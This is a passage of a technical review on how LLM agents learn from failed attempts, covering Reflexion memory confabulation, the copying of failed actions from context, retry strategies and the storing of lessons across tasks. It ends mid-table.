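A reflection can be wrong about more than the cause of a failure. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examined the published logs of Reflexion runs on AlfWorld with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model now several years old. The agent had written at least one reflection on 50 tasks. On 16 of these, at least half of the reflections after the first were near-copies of earlier ones. None of the 121 reflections on those 16 tasks named the object the agent was supposed to handle.

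In one of these tasks, the agent had to put a cool mug into a coffee machine. All 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, even though the harness presented the correct task at the start of every attempt. Dixit and colleagues call this memory confabulation, after the psychological term for mistaking something made up for something observed.

Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks to test whether the false memories had caused the failures, this time wiping the agent's memory before every attempt. Two tasks that had taken seven and eight trials with reflections now took one each. The agent still did not solve the other 14 within ten attempts, so Dixit and colleagues conclude that those tasks were too hard for it. However, their figures for the original runs are inconsistent. They list between 2 and 14 trials to a solution for the 16 tasks, but also count none as solved within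 ten. If the trial counts are right, agents with false reflections eventually solved tasks that the agent without memory did not. The evidence that confabulation causes failure therefore comes mainly from two tasks.

The somewhat newer GPT-4o-mini named the correct object in all 142 of its reflections on the same tasks, but it solved only two of the 16. Remembering the task correctly was evidently not enough to work out how to do it.

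The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes self-reinforcing error as the central risk of reflective memory. It discusses a possible safeguard: making the agent cite specific events for each conclusion. Dixit and colleagues tried a version of this by requiring GPT-3.5 Turbo to quote the failed step before explaining it. The agent solved two of the 16 tasks, no more than it did without any memory.

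They then replaced part of the self-diagnosis with a program that searched the log for repeated actions and actions that had no effect. The agent received the program's findings and a restatement of the task. The share of reflections that named the right object rose from 0% to 86%, which is less impressive than it sounds because the prompt now repeated the task. The agent solved three of the 16 tasks. It had failed the additional one both without memory and when it had to quote the failed step.

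Later models can also write a critique of a mistake and then repeat it. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write trick questions of the kind psychologists use to test careful thinking. The questions had to be new, and each needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one. The models had no environment to act in, so the task resembles a restart only in that each model criticised its failed questions and tried again.

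When a second try failed, it failed in the same way as the first in 85% of cases. Written advice lowered this rate only slightly, from 89% for models that simply replaced their failed questions to between 84% and 85% for models that received their own explanation, keywords or instructions. Some of this repetition would happen by chance, because one kind of failure can be more common than the others.

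### What a correct diagnosis is worth

Despite these failures, the content of a reflection can matter. In *SRPO* (2026), a paper on training models with reflections, reflections on the problem at hand raised performance by 7.5 points. Reflections of the same length taken from unrelated problems did about as well as no reflections.

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *BenchTrace*, measured how often models diagnose failures correctly. They collected 1,821 recorded attempts at games, shopping and travel planning, and annotated the important failures in each. Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1 detected that something had gone wrong in about 94% of the records, but correctly identified, located and explained the failure in fewer than 30%.

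The researchers then gave agents a record of one failure and placed them just before the point where a similar failure could happen. For errors confined to a single step, agents avoided the failure 48.5% of the time when the model had diagnosed the earlier one correctly, and 37.3% otherwise. The figures also imply that agents avoided the failure only about 21% of the time when the model had found the right step but misread the cause, which is worse than when it had picked the wrong step. These are correlations, and some failures may be both easier to explain and easier to avoid.

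*DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer test, with 12 recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The agents wrote programs for large planning problems, such as deciding where to build warehouses. Each program had to find a nearly optimal solution by a prescribed method, and another model read the code to check the method. After a failed first attempt, one agent started again from the original task, while the other received its old program and a written diagnosis based on the program's output and the checker's comments.

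Of 119 problems failed on the first attempt, a single retry with reflection solved 94 and a single fresh retry solved 67. After nine retries, the totals were 117 with reflection and 110 with fresh starts. Reflection therefore mostly reduced the number of retries needed, since fresh starts eventually solved nearly as many problems.

Written self-criticism helped most when the feedback named the defect. When the checker had rejected the method, the next attempt with self-criticism met every requirement in 41 of 44 cases. When the solution was only too far from the optimum, the feedback included only an instruction to improve it, and self-criticism repaired 25 of 64 cases. LEAF's robot agents likewise gained much more from being told why they had failed than from being told only that they had.

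One problem involved cutting stock material into ordered lengths with as little waste as possible. Claude Sonnet 5 found a solution that used 87 pieces, which was the minimum. But its program reported the solution as optimal after comparing only the cutting patterns it had generated, which didn't prove that no better solution existed. When Sonnet 5 simply tried again without reflection, it repeated this unjustified claim in all ten attempts. With the checker's explanation, it corrected the program on its second attempt.

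That mistake greatly affects the overall result, because Sonnet 5 made 92 of the 96 claims of this kind. If the researchers had accepted them, the advantage of reflection after one retry would have shrunk from 27 problems to 8. Agents with reflection also had their previous code, and Cheng and colleagues did not test how much of the gain came from that.

### Showing the reflections less often

An agent usually can't tell whether its own diagnosis is correct. Always following the diagnosis may waste every remaining attempt on a false explanation, but ignoring it may mean discarding the correct one. Researchers describe this as a trade-off between exploitation (acting on what one has learned) and exploration (trying alternatives).

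Bai and colleagues studied the trade-off by varying how often an agent saw its reflections. The agent still wrote a reflection after every failure, but before the next attempt the harness randomly showed or hid the stored reflections. Hidden reflections stayed in memory and could reappear later. Across versions of the agent, the chance of seeing them ranged from 0% to 100%. All versions shared the same first attempts and used GPT-4o-mini, which is much older than the models in the main comparison. The agent had six attempts at each of 134 AlfWorld tasks and five at each of 100 HotPotQA questions.

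| Chance of hiding the reflections | AlfWorld tasks solved | HotPotQA questions solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (always shown) | 76.1% | 49% |
| 25% | 81.3% | 45% |
| 50% | 77.6% | 49% |
| 75% | 76.1% | 46% |
| 100% (never shown) | 74.6% | 50% |

The experiment doesn't establish a best rate of hiding reflections. Hiding them a quarter of the time gave the best result on AlfWorld but the worst on HotPotQA. Even on AlfWorld, its lead over always showing them is uncertain, at 5.2 points with an interval from −3.7 to +14.2. Compared with never showing them, success averaged over all six attempts was 7.1 points higher, with an interval that excludes zero (+0.9 to +13.3).

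The timing of the successes is more informative. On AlfWorld, the agent that always saw its reflections went from solving 56.7% of tasks to 76.1% by its third attempt, and solved no new ones after that. The agent that never saw them improved more slowly but was still solving new tasks on its sixth attempt, when it reached 74.6%. This is what one would expect if useful reflections help quickly and useless ones keep the agent stuck.

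An agent can stay stuck even when it changes its actions. The AlfWorld agent exactly repeated an earlier failed attempt about 11% of the time when the harness showed it the reflections, compared with 38% when the harness hid them. On HotPotQA the rates were about 5% and 20%. Reflections made the agent vary its actions more, but its final success rate hardly differed from that of an agent that never saw any. On HotPotQA, only 6% of later attempts that differed from the failed ones succeeded.

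The two approaches also solved different tasks. On AlfWorld, the agent solved 15 tasks when always shown the reflections that it missed when never shown them, and 13 the other way round. Across all five settings, it recovered 49 of the 58 tasks it had failed at first, compared with 33 in the best single setting. Part of the gap between 49 and 33 is luck, because five runs with identical settings would also have solved somewhat different tasks.

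### Dividing the remaining attempts

Bai and colleagues' own remedy, VEX², has a language model plan how to use all the remaining attempts. After each failure, the model receives the record of every failed attempt and the number of attempts left. It then lists different strategies, assigns each a share of those attempts and writes guidance for the next one. It should keep choices that the record supports and reconsider the others.

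In the kosher salt case, the model had five attempts left. It assigned three to a different product, one to the same product after checking its options, one to a new search and none to repeating the purchase unchanged. The agent opened three different products over its next three attempts and succeeded on the third.

VEX² solved more cases than memory-free retry with every model on both benchmarks.

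| Model | Gain on MiniWoB in points (95% interval) | Gain on WebShop in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +6.6 (+2.2 to +12.0) | +16 (+9 to +23) |
| GPT-5.4 nano | +4.5 (+0.5 to +9.4) | +17 (+10 to +25) |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | +1.6 (−1.1 to +4.4) | +8 (−1 to +17) |

Both intervals for GLM-4.7-FlashX, the model that gained least from written memory in general, include zero, so it is uncertain whether VEX² helps that model. VEX² also did not clearly beat Reflexion with GPT-5.4 nano, where it led by about one point on each benchmark. With the other two models, VEX² beat Reflexion by between 2.8 and 12 points, and those intervals exclude zero.

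The harness passes the plan to the agent as text but does not enforce its division of attempts. Bai and colleagues tested the method as a whole, so the results don't show whether the gain comes from listing alternatives, counting the remaining attempts or having the full record of failures. VEX² also used more than twice as many tokens per MiniWoB case as retrying without memory.

Another approach is to train the model itself to explore. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on sequences of three attempts at the same task, with reflections in between. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely, treats each attempt separately. Here, actions in the first attempt also earned credit for later success:

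$$G_1 = g_1 + \gamma g_2 + \gamma^2 g_3$$

In this formula, $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$ are the rewards from the three attempts, and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. Jiang and colleagues set it to 0.6, so the first attempt was credited with 0.36 of the reward from a success on the third. A failed first attempt could therefore earn credit if it uncovered something useful. The reward from the next attempt also trained the model to write better reflections. This method raised success rates over ordinary reinforcement learning by 11 percentage points on Sokoban, 14 on MineSweeper and 19 on WebShop. On MineSweeper, the trained model also played a wider variety of games than the model with ordinary training.

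## Why models repeat an action they have just seen fail

Training can make a model explore more, but most agents run on fixed weights. Such a model may repeat a failed action simply because language models tend to copy text from their input, rather than because it misdiagnosed the failure. When an action fails, a typical harness adds the model's exact action and the error message to the context. The error message should discourage the model from trying the action again, but having the action in the context may make the model more likely to repeat it.

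The experiments on this question involve ordinary failures, such as a misspelt tool name or an illegal move in a board game. Most test what the model does next in the same attempt, without a reset. The closest case to a catastrophe and a restart is a losing move in a game, after which the harness restores the position and gives the model an explanation of what went wrong.

### Measuring the effect of a failure record

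In *Feedback That Backfires*, Esmail Gumaan measured whether the record of a failed action makes a model less likely to write that action again. Gumaan calls the measure corrective gain:

$$G = \log \pi(a \mid c) - \log \pi(a \mid c_F)$$

Here $a$ is the failed action, $c$ is the context before the attempt, and $c_F$ is the same context with the failed action and its error message added. The model writes $a$ next with probability $\pi(a \mid c)$ before the attempt and $\pi(a \mid c_F)$ after it. The gain is positive if this record of the failure makes the model less likely to repeat the action, as intended, and negative if it makes the model more likely to repeat it.

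Gumaan tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights. In the first environment, a simulated office, an agent can call twelve tools for tasks such as looking up contacts and writing files. Gumaan took correct calls and broke each one in a fixed way, for example by changing `find_contact` to `find_contacts`, so that every model faced the same failures. In the second environment, where Gumaan tested three of the models, the failed actions were short Python programs with one bug each, and the Python interpreter produced the error messages.

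The gain was negative for every model in both environments. On tool calls it averaged −1.03 nats per token. A nat is the unit of a natural logarithm, so the record multiplied the probability of each token in the failed call by an average factor of

$$e^{1.03} \approx 2.8$$

Gumaan describes this as a factor of 2.8 in the odds. Over a whole call, the rise averaged 17.38 nats, a factor of about 35 million. A factor that large is possible only if the models were initially extremely unlikely to write these calls.

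Two other measures are easier to interpret. Gumaan compared the probability of the failed call with those of the correct call and two other wrong ones. The failed call's share of the total rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. Under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, the models produced the exact failed call in 19% of cases after the attempt and in none before it. The rate after the attempt was 43% for SmolLM2-135M, the smallest model, and zero for Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B.

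### Copying and meaning

One possible explanation is that small models don't understand error messages. Gumaan tested this by replacing the error message with a neutral reply, "Call recorded." If $c_N$ is the context with the failed call and this neutral reply, the change in log-probability splits into two parts:

$$-G = \underbrace{\log \pi(a \mid c_N) - \log \pi(a \mid c)}_{\text{copying}} + \underbrace{\log \pi(a \mid c_F) - \log \pi(a \mid c_N)}_{\text{meaning}}$$

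The two $c_N$ terms cancel, so the copying and meaning terms add up to the total effect. The copying term is the effect of having the call in the context. The meaning term is the further effect of saying that the call failed. The record works as intended only if the meaning term is negative and larger in magnitude than the copying term.

For SmolLM2-135M, copying added 21.69 nats and meaning added 2.23, for a total of 23.92. Across the six models, copying accounted for 83% of the effect on tool calls. The error message made repetition slightly more likely, perhaps because it named the tool and the argument again. On the Python programs, the message made repetition slightly less likely, so its content had some effect, but copying had a far stronger one.

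Shortening or lengthening the message had no measurable effect, even when the longer version named the argument that the model should have used. But repetition became more likely when the message quoted the failed call, and more likely still when the same call had failed two or three times. In another test, Gumaan recorded the failure of a different wrong call, and the call under test was 13.71 nats less likely than when its own failure was on record. The correct call also became more likely, since it shares most of its wording with the failed one, but by only 4.30 nats.

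### Four remedies

Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, choose its own actions on 24 office tasks, with greedy decoding and up to six steps per task. The standard harness kept the failed call and the error message. The four remedies were an instruction not to repeat a failed call, a clean retry that deletes the failed step, a short description of the failure that omits the call, and a ban that stops the model from producing the exact text of a failed call.

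| What the harness did after a failure | Failed actions that exactly repeated an earlier one | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error message | 31% | 42% |
| Also told the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| Deleted the failed step (clean retry) | 80% | 33% |
| Described the failure without the call | 16% | 33% |
| Kept the record but banned the failed text | 8% | 42% |

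The ban clearly reduced repetition. The description probably did too, though its interval just includes zero. In the fixed tests on all six models, leaving out the call removed 76% of the harmful effect. A bare note that an attempt had failed worked at least as well as a description of the error, so the benefit came from leaving out the call, not from describing the error.

With the instruction, the model solved four more tasks than with the standard harness, but the effect on repetition was too uncertain to count as a reduction. In the fixed tests, the instruction barely changed the probability of repeating the call. Gumaan has no explanation for the extra successes, and the finding needs replicating because it comes from one model and 24 tasks.

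Neither the ban nor the description led to more solved tasks than the standard harness. One task, converting 88 kilometres to miles and saving the result in a file, shows why. The model converted the distance correctly but then wrote a file call that the harness could not read, and repeated that call until it ran out of steps. With the ban in place, it made the same mistake in a call that differed only by an extra argument made of pieces of the error message.

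### Why deleting the failure did worst

Under greedy decoding, the same context always produces the same action. A clean retry restores the context that led to the failure, so the model makes the same mistake until its steps run out. If a model fails the same way five times in a row, four of those failures are repeats, so a repeat rate of 80% is close to the highest possible.

This is consistent with the experiments in which agents solved some tasks by retrying without memory. Those agents sampled their tokens at random, so a retry could begin differently from the same context.

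Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, recommends the opposite of what Gumaan's result suggests and advises developers to clear the context before every retry. In Yang's model of context contamination, the first attempt succeeds with probability $p_0$. Every later attempt has the failure in its context and succeeds with a lower probability, $p_1$. The chance of success within $K$ attempts is then

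$$1 - (1 - p_0)(1 - p_1)^{K-1}$$

Yang fitted this formula to one published result on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The agent solved 76.1% of the problems on its first attempt and 81.2% within three consecutive attempts. Three independent attempts at 76.1% would have solved 98.6%. To match 81.2%, $p_1$ has to be 11.3%. If each attempt has eight steps, this means that a failure in the context raises the error rate per step about sevenfold, from 3.4% to 23.9%.

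The close fit is weak evidence, because a formula with one free parameter can always match one result. The problems that remained after the first attempt were probably also harder than average, which would lower later success without any contamination. Yang reports two other agents that started each attempt afresh, and they fell even further short of the success rate predicted for independent attempts. One solved 33.2% of problems on its first attempt and 49.5% within five, compared with a predicted 86.7%. Yang attributes this gap to task difficulty, but does not rule out that difficulty also explains the first result. The proof that clearing the context always helps assumes that a recorded failure raises the error rate.

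### Illegal moves and losing moves

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, repeated the measurement with eight small models in Connect Four, Othello and Sokoban. A move in these games can fail because it is illegal, such as dropping a disc into a full column, or because it is legal but loses. In Connect Four, a losing move let the opponent win on the next turn. In Sokoban, it pushed the box to a place that made the puzzle unsolvable.

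The losing Sokoban push is a small catastrophe because no later move can repair it. The harness sent the model a message that the push had made the puzzle unsolvable, restored the position and prompted it for another move.

On average, the record again made the failed move more likely, with a gain of −1.38 nats per token. But only four of the eight models showed this effect clearly, and one of them, Qwen3-0.6B, accounted for much of the average. For Llama-3.2-1B, the record made the failed move less likely, as intended.

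The effect was clear for illegal moves, where the gain was −1.61. It was less clear for losing moves, where the gain was −0.39, with an interval from −0.90 to +0.06. The losing-move result comes from only 23 positions. The record made losing moves more likely in Connect Four but had no clear effect on fatal pushes in Sokoban. These results don't establish that models learn better from a severe failure than from an illegal move.

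The layout of the prompt also matters. When Gumaan gave Qwen2.5-0.5B the puzzle Sokoban in the ordinary chat format, the record of an illegal move had no clear effect on whether the model repeated it. In the format of RAGEN, a system for training agents on such games, the record made the model clearly more likely to repeat the move.

Gumaan also tested five published versions of the model OLMo 2 1B to find when in training the effect arises. The base model, which had only learned to predict text, already showed the effect, with a gain of −0.52. Training on example answers barely changed the gain. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, changed it most. After that stage, the gain was −0.12, and its interval included zero.

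DPO removed the model's tendency to copy but did not make it better at using the failure message. After DPO, the message made the model slightly more likely to repeat the failed move. This result comes from one small model and one training recipe, so the cause could be DPO in general or the particular answers in the training data.

### The model's own mistakes

In both studies, most of the failed actions were mistakes that Gumaan had constructed. An agent acting freely chooses its own failed actions, and these are usually ones to which it gave a high probability. Gumaan had not planned to compare the two cases, but the comparison changes the meaning of the main result. The table shows how often greedy decoding would produce the failed move.

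| Failed move | Before the attempt | After a record that includes the move | After a description that omits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability below 1% before the attempt | 0% | 22% | 0% |
| Probability above 30% before the attempt | 91% | 38% | 60% |
| A likely mistake proposed by the model itself | 66% | 32% | 36% |

The record of a failed attempt can lead the model to play a move it would not otherwise have played. If the model was already likely to play the move, the record makes repetition less likely, but the model still repeats the move in more than a third of cases. Across all the moves, the model's earlier preference for a move mattered much less once the move was in the transcript. Each additional nat of log-probability before the attempt corresponded to only 0.18 nats after it.

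A failed move in the transcript therefore does not always make a model more likely to repeat it. The large effect on tool calls in *Feedback That Backfires* came from constructed errors that the models had been very unlikely to make, and Gumaan has not repeated that test with the models' own errors. Keeping the record of a model's own likely mistakes may be better than deleting it, at least under greedy decoding.

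The results fitted this pattern when two of the small models played whole games. With the standard record, 72% of failed moves exactly repeated an earlier one, compared with 94% after clean retries. An instruction not to repeat moves made no difference (71%), and neither did a description without the move (75%). The ban cut exact repeats to 3%, but the models mostly replaced one illegal move with another, so the share of illegal moves fell only from 81% to 79%.

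### How far the problem reaches larger models

Within each model family that Gumaan tested on tool calls, the larger model copied less. A line through the six results reaches zero copying at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out a single model moves that point to anywhere between 20 and 79 billion. Gumaan warns against using this estimate as a prediction. The strongest current models are far larger than any in these tests and have had much more training.

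*The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on AlfWorld. In ordinary runs, the model completed 40.1% of tasks when its history contained no failed actions, but only 6.7% when failures and their error messages made up at least 40% of the text. Hard tasks produce both more errors and fewer successes, so this comparison does not show that the errors in the context lowered the completion rate.

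For a fairer test, Wang and colleagues stopped runs partway through and continued each one several times from the same state, with the same number of actions left. They inserted one to three failed actions and error messages into the history of some continuations, and neutral text of the same length into others. The table shows the change in success, in percentage points, for runs stopped a quarter of the way through.

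| Turns inserted | Failed actions | Neutral text | Extra loss from failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7 | −0.9 | 3.8 |
| 2 | −5.7 | −3.8 | 1.9 |
| 3 | −8.2 | −5.6 | 2.6 |

Keeping failures in the history did some harm, but with two or three turns, most of the drop in success also occurred with neutral text. Removing one real failure raised success by 2 to 2.5 points. Removing two raised it by 14 to 20 points, but that test used a different set of runs and also shortened the context. Wang and colleagues measured whether the agent completed the task, so these figures don't show how often it repeated the failed actions.

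They also trained models to make fewer errors. Ordinary training on outcomes gives two successful runs the same reward, even if one of them contains many invalid actions. Wang and colleagues added a second score, the share of tool calls that worked, and combined the two:

$$\hat{A} = (1 - \lambda)A_{\text{success}} + \lambda A_{\text{valid}}$$

Each $A$ scores a run against other runs at the same task, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second score. On AlfWorld, Qwen3-8B succeeded 41.2% of the time with this method, up from 31.2% with ordinary training. Failures fell from 8.7% to 2.8% of the history. Success also rose by 3.3 to 6.5 points in five other combinations of model and task, including mathematics with code and questions about charts.

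The method mainly prevents failures and does not directly teach a model what to do after one. The trained model still completed 52.4% of the AlfWorld runs that contained an error, compared with 21.0% for a model given ordinary training. But the two models made errors in different runs, so some of this gain could come from easier tasks or milder mistakes.

Wang and colleagues did not insert or remove failures in the larger commercial models' histories, so they have only correlations for these models. On AlfWorld, GPT-5.1 completed 80.5% of the runs that contained no error and 33.3% of the runs that contained one.

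In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) placed a wrong answer in the conversation, as if the model had given it earlier or the user had suggested it, and then asked the question again. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are large models but not the newest, all did worse. Performance fell by 38% on mathematical problems and 40% on programming problems. Nobody told the models that the earlier answer was wrong, so the experiment shows that large models copy errors, but not whether they still do so after clear feedback.

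Reasoning before answering may make models less likely to repeat a failed action. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which models kept a running total over many turns, with errors planted in their earlier answers. Their later answers became less accurate as the number of errors in the history increased. Larger models were no less affected, but models that reasoned before each answer were not affected.

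That protection may not extend to errors in the reasoning itself. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) found that large models almost always recognised an irrelevant thought when asked to judge it, but often failed to recover when researchers inserted the same kind of thought into the models' own reasoning.

Copying also can't fully explain why the robot agents in LEAF kept sliding a card out by the same end, because they changed the details of their commands between attempts. A harness that blocks exact repeats would not have stopped them.

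### The knowing-doing gap

A model can also work out the right action and then take another one, which researchers call the knowing-doing gap. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap in a game where the model repeatedly presses one of several buttons, each with a different average reward. To do well, the model has to try enough buttons to find a good one.

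The researchers asked the language model Gemma 2 27B to apply a standard algorithm for such games. The algorithm scores each button by its average reward so far, plus a bonus that is larger for buttons the player has seldom pressed. The model worked out the right button 87% of the time, but it pressed that button in only 21% of those cases. In 58% of them, it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

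The same experiments show that this preference is distinct from simple copying. Schmied and colleagues filled the history with up to 100 repetitions of one action, whatever its reward. The 2-billion-weight version of Gemma 2 chose the most frequent action in as many as 96% of cases, compared with only 14% for the 27-billion-weight version. Although the larger model rarely copied, it still left about a third of the buttons untried after 50 presses when it had ten to choose from.

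Training the small model on the game's rewards reduced how often it chose the most frequent action from 70% to 35% when the history contained at most ten repetitions. The model still chose that action often when the history contained many repetitions. Adding a reward for trying a new button increased the share of buttons it tried from 50% to 70%.

The most effective change was to make the model try every button once at the start. With that rule, Gemma 2 27B performed nearly as well as the algorithm. The model could choose well once it had a result for every button, but without the rule it seldom pressed untried buttons.

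## Lessons stored from many earlier failures

An agent can't try every move in every task, so to benefit from earlier failures it has to carry something over to new tasks. In many systems, a language model condenses finished attempts into short lessons, and the harness adds them to the context of later attempts. The failures in this research are ordinary, such as buying the wrong product or losing a game of poker. The agents keep lessons from these failures, but they usually move on to a similar new task instead of restarting the one they failed.

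A lesson that stays in memory for hundreds of tasks can help more than a reflection on a single task, or do more harm if it is wrong.

### How a wrong rule can return

An agent can store records of what happened, rules inferred from those records, or both. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) argues that a wrong rule may come back after someone deletes it.

Suppose an agent in AlfWorld tries to heat a tomato in the microwave without picking it up first, and nothing happens. The agent wrongly concludes that the microwave is broken and stores a rule to use the stove instead. On later tasks it goes straight to the stove. When a model then reads the records of those tasks to extract new lessons, it finds repeated attempts that avoid the microwave and may write the same rule again. Deleting the original rule doesn't prevent this, because the records still contain the behaviour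 it caused. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction.

They express the chance that it happens in one round of lesson-writing as a product:

$$\Pr(\text{a bad rule returns and is stored}) = q\,\alpha\,\eta$$

Here $q$ is the chance that the records include an attempt made with a bad rule in the context, $\alpha$ is the chance that the model then writes a bad rule, and $\eta$ is the chance that the system stores it. For example, with values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the formula gives 18%. This figure includes bad rules the model would have written anyway, and the formula doesn't imply that bad rules multiply over time.

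Wang and colleagues compared different kinds of memory on AlfWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a text game about simple science experiments. They tested three models, Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B-it. In each of ten rounds, an agent attempted 50 training tasks and updated its memory. The researchers then froze the memory and tested the agent on separate tasks. The table shows success after the tenth round, first averaged over all nine combinations of model and benchmark and then for Llama-4-Scout on two of the benchmarks.

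| What the agent stored | Average of nine | Llama, AlfWorld | Llama, ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% | 29.3% | 9.4% |
| Rules | 49.0% | 42.7% | 18.9% |
| Records and rules | 49.3% | 33.3% | 7.2% |
| Records | 53.5% | 41.6% | 20.0% |
| Records, with temporary rules | 59.9% | 54.7% | 30.6% |

On average, agents did better with any of these memories than with none. But storing rules as well as records lowered success in seven of the nine combinations. On all three benchmarks, Llama-4-Scout did worse with both than with either alone.

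The largest drop in success came from ExpeL, an older method that extracts rules from an agent's successes and failures. Llama-4-Scout solved 7.2% of AlfWorld tasks with ExpeL and 29.3% without any memory. ExpeL helped the other two models on AlfWorld, raising success from 70.4% to 88.0% for Qwen3-Coder-Next and from 72.7% to 96.7% for Gemma-4-31B-it. The title *More Memory, Worse Agents* therefore fits Llama-4-Scout much better than the other two models.

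### Keeping records and discarding rules

Wang and colleagues' own method, Anti-Persistence, performs best in the table. The harness stores only records of attempts and their outcomes. For each new task, it retrieves up to five records of similar tasks. It can pass them to the agent unchanged or have a model turn them into temporary advice: useful actions from successes, a general plan from successes, or warnings from failures. After the task, the harness deletes the advice and keeps the new record.

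The harness chooses among these four options by giving each a score:

$$\text{score}(\mu) = \hat r(\mu) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_\mu}}$$

The first term, $\hat r(\mu)$, is the average result of option $\mu$ on similar earlier tasks, minus a small deduction if writing the advice took an extra model call. $N$ is the number of earlier results the harness looks up, and $n_\mu$ is how many of them came from this option. Like the bonus in Schmied and colleagues' button game, the second term favours options the harness has seldom used.

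Wang and colleagues constructed an example in which the agent has to heat an egg and put it on a dining table. The harness looks up ten earlier results. Warnings were used in two of them and averaged 0.65, so with $c = 0.5$ their score is 0.65 + 0.54 = 1.19. Unchanged records were also used twice but averaged only 0.10, for a score of 0.64. Warnings score highest of the four, so a model reads the failed attempts at similar tasks. In one, the agent had tried to heat a tomato it wasn't holding. The model writes a warning to pick up the egg before heating it, and the harness deletes this warning after the task.

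Wang and colleagues tested deletion directly by comparing this method with a version that stored the advice for later tasks. Storing the advice lowered Llama-4-Scout's success rate from 54.7% to 26.7% on AlfWorld and from 46.3% to 34.0% on WebShop. Qwen3-Coder-Next's success rate fell by 3.3 and 6.7 percentage points on the same benchmarks, respectively.

This is good evidence that storing the advice did harm, but it doesn't establish that wrong rules returned through the records, because direct reuse of bad advice would have the same effect. The evidence for the cycle is only correlational. Wang and colleagues flagged a stored rule as harmful if agents that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than agents that did not. In most of the six settings they examined, rules that descended from a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged too. The largest gap was 55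 points, for Llama-4-Scout on AlfWorld. However, a sound rule could be flagged just because the harness retrieved it for hard tasks, and so could its descendants.

In an experiment on 30 tasks with simulated apps, GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of correct and incorrect rules for Qwen3-Coder-Next to use. Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23% of the time with no rules, 40% with correct ones and 20% with incorrect ones. The drop from incorrect rules amounted to only about one task, and the researchers did not examine what the agent would have learnt from those attempts. To test the cycle causally, researchers could plant a wrong rule, delete it, and check whether it reappears more often than in runs that never contained it.

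Vetting the rules gave mixed results. On WebShop, having GPT-5.5 check each new rule before storing it raised the success rate of a rules-only memory from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when the researchers added the approved rules permanently to Anti-Persistence, the success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%.

Plain records also did well in an earlier comparison with older models. In *Evo-Memory*, Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a stream of separate questions and tool-use problems. A simple method that retrieved similar past attempts raised the model's average score from 0.54 to 0.59, but two versions of Dynamic Cheatsheet, the single sheet of notes that Bai and colleagues also tested, lowered it to 0.52.

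### Blaming a good decision for bad luck

A lesson can be wrong even when the record behind it is accurate. Psychologists call it outcome bias when someone judges a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time.

Suppose an agent has to evacuate a simulated town by one of two roads. In earlier simulations, convoys got through in 202 of 240 attempts by the coast road (84%) and 145 of 240 by the mountain road (60%). The agent sensibly chooses the coast road, but a rockfall hits the convoy and everyone dies. The coast road's record is now 202 out of 241, which is still 84%. If the agent decides to avoid the coast road and takes the mountain road instead, it raises the risk of another catastrophe from about 16% to about 40%.

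Repeating the decision that led to the catastrophe is correct here if the restarted simulation generates new random events. If it replays the same events, the rockfall will hit the coast road again and the agent should switch roads. An agent therefore needs to know whether the events will repeat before it can learn the right lesson.

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether lessons written by models carry this bias. The success rates in the evacuation example come from a sample task in that paper, but the paper's tasks were routine. In each of 256 invented settings, an agent had to do a job such as exporting sales records with one of two tools. A log gave each tool's success rate over at least 180 runs. The better tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%. A failure meant only that someone had to redo the job by hand.

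Nakayashiki scripted a previous run in which an agent chose the better tool, but the tool failed because of a temporary error. A model then wrote a lesson from this run, following the instructions of ReasoningBank, a memory system that uses one prompt after successes and another after failures. A fresh session of the same model received the run's log, its result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run. In other sessions, an unrelated note replaced the lesson. Every session had the log and result, so the lesson added no evidence about the tools.

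Across 11 models, agents chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time with the lesson and 0.4% of the time with the unrelated note. The rate was also 0.4% with a lesson the model had written after the better tool succeeded. The failure lesson raised the rate by about 4 percentage points when the log included a statement that failures were independent, and by about 18 points when it didn't. Without that statement, switching is not clearly a mistake, because a recent failure could mean the tool has broken.

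The models varied widely around this average. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after reading such a lesson, while Claude Haiku 5.5 chose it 13 times in 256 and GPT-6 Luna 8 times. The table shows results for the other six models and for two attempts to remove the bias. In one, Nakayashiki told the lesson-writing model to judge the decision only by what was known before the outcome. In the other, Nakayashiki gave the model the same neutral instruction after successes and failures, and allowed it to say that nothing needed to change.

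| Choice of the worse tool after bad luck | Original lesson | Told to judge the decision | Neutral instruction | Unrelated note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
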